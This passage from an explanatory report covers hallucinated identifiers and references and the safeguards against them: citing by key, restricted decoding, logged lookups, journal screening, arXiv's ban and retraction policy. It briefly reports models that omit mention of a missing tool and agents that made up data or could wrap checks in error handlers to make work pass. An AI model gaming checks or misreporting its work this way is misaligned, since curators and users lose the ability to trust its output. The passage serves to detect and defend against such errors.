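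OpenAI tests something similar by giving a model a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention the problem. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. The ratio doesn't show how often Astra still fails. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour.

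A second OpenAI test used real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. The gain was largest at low reasoning settings, which matters because people often use these cheap, fast settings for large batches of lookups.

For a table of genes, an honest report of failure would be "8 of 10 symbols mapped; no identifier found for ANKS6 or MAP1LC3C". A user can ask for such a report and ask the model to mark any identifier it recalled from memory as unverified. But the model then has to judge its own answers, and the small models that accepted invented bacteria did so even when the prompt gave them the option not to. Having code mark every string as unverified until a lookup succeeds is more reliable.

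### Citing by key

A model can't garble a reference that it never writes. Aaron Tay, the librarian who tested ChatGPT on the reference with 43 citations, describes in two articles how academic search tools can use this fact. In the version that Tay published after arXiv announced its ban, the steps are:

1. A search program fetches records from an index such as OpenAlex and gives each one a short key: R1, R2, R3 and so on.
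2. The model receives the records and drafts an answer, supporting each statement with a key alone. It might write "The Earth's vegetation has become greener since the 1980s (R2)".
3. A script compares every key in the draft with the list of fetched records. R2 passes. If the search returned five records and the draft contains R9, the check fails and the program has the model write the answer again.
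4. Ordinary code replaces R2 with the authors, title, journal, year and DOI from the index record.

ChatGPT 3.5 put the vegetation paper in the wrong journal and the wrong year, then gave it a DOI to match. With this method it could not have made those errors, because it would have written only "R2". The method would also have suited the PNAS commentary, which already had a PubMed ID to use as the key for every paper.

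The script guarantees that every key corresponds to a record the search returned. A model might still name a study without a key, so a well-designed program would also reject text that looks like a citation but has no key. If the index contains a record for a nonexistent paper, the program will still cite that paper with a perfectly formatted reference. This is why Tay thinks the method suits a curated index better than the open web, where a page that merely cites a false reference can be mistaken for evidence that the work exists.

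Tay tried it on 100 references, 50 each from the search tools Consensus and Undermind. A checking service confidently matched 93 of them to a real work, though 14 of those had small errors, mostly in the year or the journal. It flagged the other seven as suspicious. Tay checked those by hand, and all seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing DOI or a preprint's older title. In one record, "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen".

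None of the 100 was fabricated. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but two small 2024 studies that Tay cites also found essentially no invented references in tools of this kind. Consensus and Undermind don't fully disclose how they work, so it isn't certain that this exact method explains the result.

None of the four steps tests whether R2 supports the sentence. The model may have taken the statement from R3 and written the wrong key, or it may have overstated what R2 found. Programs such as SemanticCite try to catch these errors by comparing the claim with the paper's full text and labelling the claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain. Tay considers none of these methods foolproof.

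### Restricting output to a list

Software can also prevent a model from writing an invalid identifier. Before the model picks each token, the software compares the partial identifier with a list of valid ones, sets the probability of any token that can't continue a valid identifier to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose the list has only three Gene Ontology codes: GO:0005634 (nucleus), GO:0005829 (cytosol) and GO:0005515 (protein binding). If each digit is one token and the model has written "GO:0005", the next digit must be 6, 8 or 5.

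| Next digit | Model's own probability | After restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% |
| Any other | 60% | 0% |

If the model writes 6, the only code on the list that still fits is the one for the nucleus, and the software forces the last two digits to be 3 and 4. The result is always a real code. But the model may have written 6 as part of a number that is not on the list, in which case something gets labelled as the nucleus only because the two numbers start with the same digits.

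If the registry never issued that other number, the restriction has replaced an invented identifier that a lookup would have caught with a misassigned one that passes. Restricting output without any other check can therefore make a database worse, because it eliminates nonexistent codes but leaves errors that are harder to find. Retrieval had a similar effect on SNOMED CT codes.

The list should include an entry such as "NONE", so that the model has a valid option when no code fits. The software can also record how much probability it removed. In the example, the model put 60% on digits that match no code on the list, which is a good sign that it was guessing. A program could send such cases to a person, but it would miss those where the model is confident about a wrong code that is on the list.

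To detect a misassigned code, software needs a record of the intended concept. The model should therefore output the concept's name before the code, so that software can compare the name with the registry's label for that code. AI4Curation recommends this check.

For references, restricting only the DOI is not enough. If the model still writes the authors and title, it can attach a working DOI to a paper that doesn't exist, and a reader who clicks the link will reach a different, real article. Citing by key avoids this because code fills in every field from the same record.

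### Rules for the pipeline

A check only helps if the program acts on its result. The simplest rule is to stop when an identifier doesn't resolve, as the one-line test for gene symbols does. That is impractical for a run of 100,000 records, and a programmer tired of the interruptions may switch the test off. For large jobs, it is better for the program to move each failed record to a separate file, report how many failed, and stop only if that number passes a limit. Every record is then still accounted for, unlike in the table join that dropped two of its ten genes without warning.

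The check should also run outside the control of any agent doing the work. An agent that can edit the code can wrap the test in an error handler, and agents in earlier experiments made up data when they could not complete a step honestly.

Logging each lookup costs very little. Suppose a model labels the nucleus with the code for the cytosol. A useful log entry would contain:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
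|---|---|---|
| Identifier the model wrote | GO:0005829 | Finding every record with the same error |
| Label the model gave | Nucleus | Showing what it meant |
| Label the registry returned | Cytosol | Revealing the mismatch |
| Result | Mismatch | Keeping "mismatch", "not found" and "not checked" apart |
| Registry release | Version and date | Repeating the check later |
| Model and prompt | Name, version and full text | Tracing other output from the same source |
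| Evidence | PubMed ID and sentence | Letting a curator judge the claim |
| Approved by | Nobody yet | Separating reviewed entries from unreviewed ones |

An entry's provenance, the part of this log that describes where it came from, should stay with the entry. A curator who finds a wrong identifier can then search for everything else that the same model wrote with the same prompt. If other databases copy the provenance along with the entry, they can find their copies after the original changes. This would help in cases like UniProt's, where thousands of sentences remained after curators had removed them at the source.

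Registries also retire and merge identifiers, so a string that passes today may fail next year. Repeating the lookups after each release catches these cases. If the log shows that an identifier resolved in March and it fails in June, the registry has probably retired it. If it never resolved, it was probably invented or mistyped. Each repeated lookup should also compare the labels, because registries sometimes rename terms.

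These rules are ordinary engineering practice, chosen to address the ways earlier pipelines failed. They did not come from an experiment, so how much they would reduce errors is unknown.

### Screening manuscripts

Journals and conferences have begun to check references when a manuscript arrives. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses iThenticate, a plagiarism detector, to compare a manuscript's references with published bibliographies, then looks up by hand the ones with odd or partial matches. This works well for chimeric references, but a fabricated reference that many papers have already copied would match perfectly, so she would not look it up.

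The publisher Frontiers says its software flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, and that some of these are false alarms. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's program to screen submissions to all the journals it owns.

The machine-learning conference ICLR is the best-documented case. GPTZero's software screened more than 700,000 references in submissions for 2026 and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts. In an earlier post, ICLR had said that hallucinated references violated its code of ethics. After people reviewed the flags, ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let the authors appeal.

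ICLR has not disclosed how many papers it rejected for this reason, but it reports 779 rejections for violations of any kind, among 19,525 submissions. At least a fifth of the roughly 1,000 flagged manuscripts were therefore not rejected on these grounds, because the flags were wrong or because the authors had withdrawn the paper.

The language-processing conference ACL made its final check much later, on papers it had already accepted. It found more than 100 that cited nonexistent work, confirmed the problems by hand and rejected the papers, although some authors might already have booked travel. The organisers later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Checking at submission would have saved reviewers' time. However, ACL notes that the accepted papers no longer had to be anonymous, which suggests that confidentiality can make it hard to run unpublished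 manuscripts through an outside service. Free programs that run on the editor's own computer avoid that problem.

Responses to a fabricated reference in a submission vary widely:

| Publisher or venue | Response |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
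| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects it and bars the authors from resubmitting it |
| ICLR 2026 | Rejected the paper, with a right of appeal |
| ACL 2026 | Rejected the paper even after acceptance |

The *Review of International Political Economy* belongs to Taylor & Francis, so an editor can be much stricter than the publisher. Asking for a revision is kinder to an author whose software garbled a real reference, but it also tells a careless author which references to replace. The new list may then pass every check even though the text still relies on claims the author never read anywhere.

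### The one-year ban at arXiv

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, announced a penalty for authors who don't check what a model wrote. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the start of his X post, in which he wrote that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". That responsibility covers plagiarised or biased text, errors, misleading content and incorrect references.

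The penalty applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Tay's examples are hallucinated references, comments from the model left in the text, and placeholder data not replaced with real results. The authors cannot submit to arXiv for a year, and after that arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may ask for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. He also said that the ban enforces existing policy.

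Co-authors normally share responsibility, but only if they agreed to be on the paper. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted the paper, but might also suspend that person.

A high standard of evidence protects authors whose references are merely odd, as in the survey that appears to have credited a *Nature* feature to its illustrator. Model use is easy to prove from a leftover chatbot comment but harder to prove from a single chimeric reference.

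Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv received about 3,350 fabricated references in a single month. If each affected paper had two, full enforcement would mean more than 1,600 cases a month, most involving several authors and all needing confirmation by a person. arXiv relies on a detection program and complaints from readers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that suitable tools exist but take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as AI tools change and users adapt. The ban may still deter authors who believe they could be caught, but testing this would require comparing the number of fabricated references before and after May 2026.

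### Correct or retract

Editors disagree most about papers that are already in print. In a commentary published alongside the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They reason that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper when they sign it, and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully.

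David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the reference's role in supporting the results. Topaz, who led the audit, agrees. He would retract a paper if false references are central to its conclusions, as in the surgical paper where 18 of 30 references were fabricated. For one or two incidental references, he thinks a correction is more proportionate because many of these are probably honest mistakes.

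Bauchner and Rivara's rule would retract all 2,810 papers in the audit, while Topaz's would start with the 246 that had three or more fabricated references. A single fabricated reference can matter more than three, however, if a paper's main argument depends on it. Some of the flagged references may be genuine, so an editor would have to confirm each case first under either policy.

Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that references are the data in a literature review or a study of citations, so inventing one that directly supports the findings is data fabrication, a recognised form of misconduct. In other papers, a false reference may only give background. Hosseini still wants a public correction in those cases, even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

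A journal can retract an unreliable paper without deciding whether anyone committed misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, points out that misconduct involves intent, which an author's institution has to judge.

The underlying disagreement is about what readers can infer about the rest of a paper from one false reference. Cabanac compares such a paper to a plane flying with nonexistent bolts. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article goes further, arguing that fabricated citations prove the authors did not read the cited works or write the paper, and has "zero trust" in any such paper. The known cases support both sides. A corrupted reference in the dental paper on carbon emissions pointed to a real preprint, and the journal could correct it. In the bowel surgery paper, almost every reference was false, and most of the author's first replacements were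 also unverifiable.

The case for retraction would be much stronger if data showed that papers with a single fabricated reference also contain more wrong numbers or unsupported claims than similar papers without one. Until then, Topaz's policy fits the evidence better, provided the editor checks every other reference and asks the author which source each affected claim came from.

A correction also has to reach people who have already saved or cited the paper. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz and colleagues propose warnings in indexing services' records and a "fabricated references" category in research integrity databases, in addition to checks before peer review and screening of older papers. The warning could appear whenever somebody finds an affected paper or imports it into a reference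 manager.

The fabricated work itself, though, has no record to which a warning could be attached. The nearest equivalent would be a public list of known fabrications that checking programs could search. A match would identify a reference like Van der Geer's as fabricated, even after hundreds of papers had cited it.

### Safeguards compared

In the table below, "caught" means that a safeguard detects or prevents nearly all errors of that kind when it works as intended. A "retired" identifier is one that used to be valid, and an "unsupported claim" cites a real source that doesn't support it. "Screening" means the checks that journals now run on reference lists. The table leaves out penalties such as arXiv's ban because they apply to authors and depend on another check to find the error.

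| Safeguard | Invented identifier | Misassigned identifier | Retired identifier | Fabricated reference | Chimeric reference | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model abstains when unsure | Partly | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Output restricted to valid identifiers | Caught | Missed | Caught, if the list is current | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Check digit, where the registry has one | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
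| Lookup alone | Caught | Missed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed |
| Lookup plus label or title | Caught | Caught | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed |
| Citing by key | Caught | Partly | Partly | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Lookup repeated after each release | Caught | Missed | Caught | Partly | Partly | Missed |
| Screening at submission | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly | Missed |
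| Person opens the record and reads the source | Caught | Caught | Partly | Caught | Caught | Caught |
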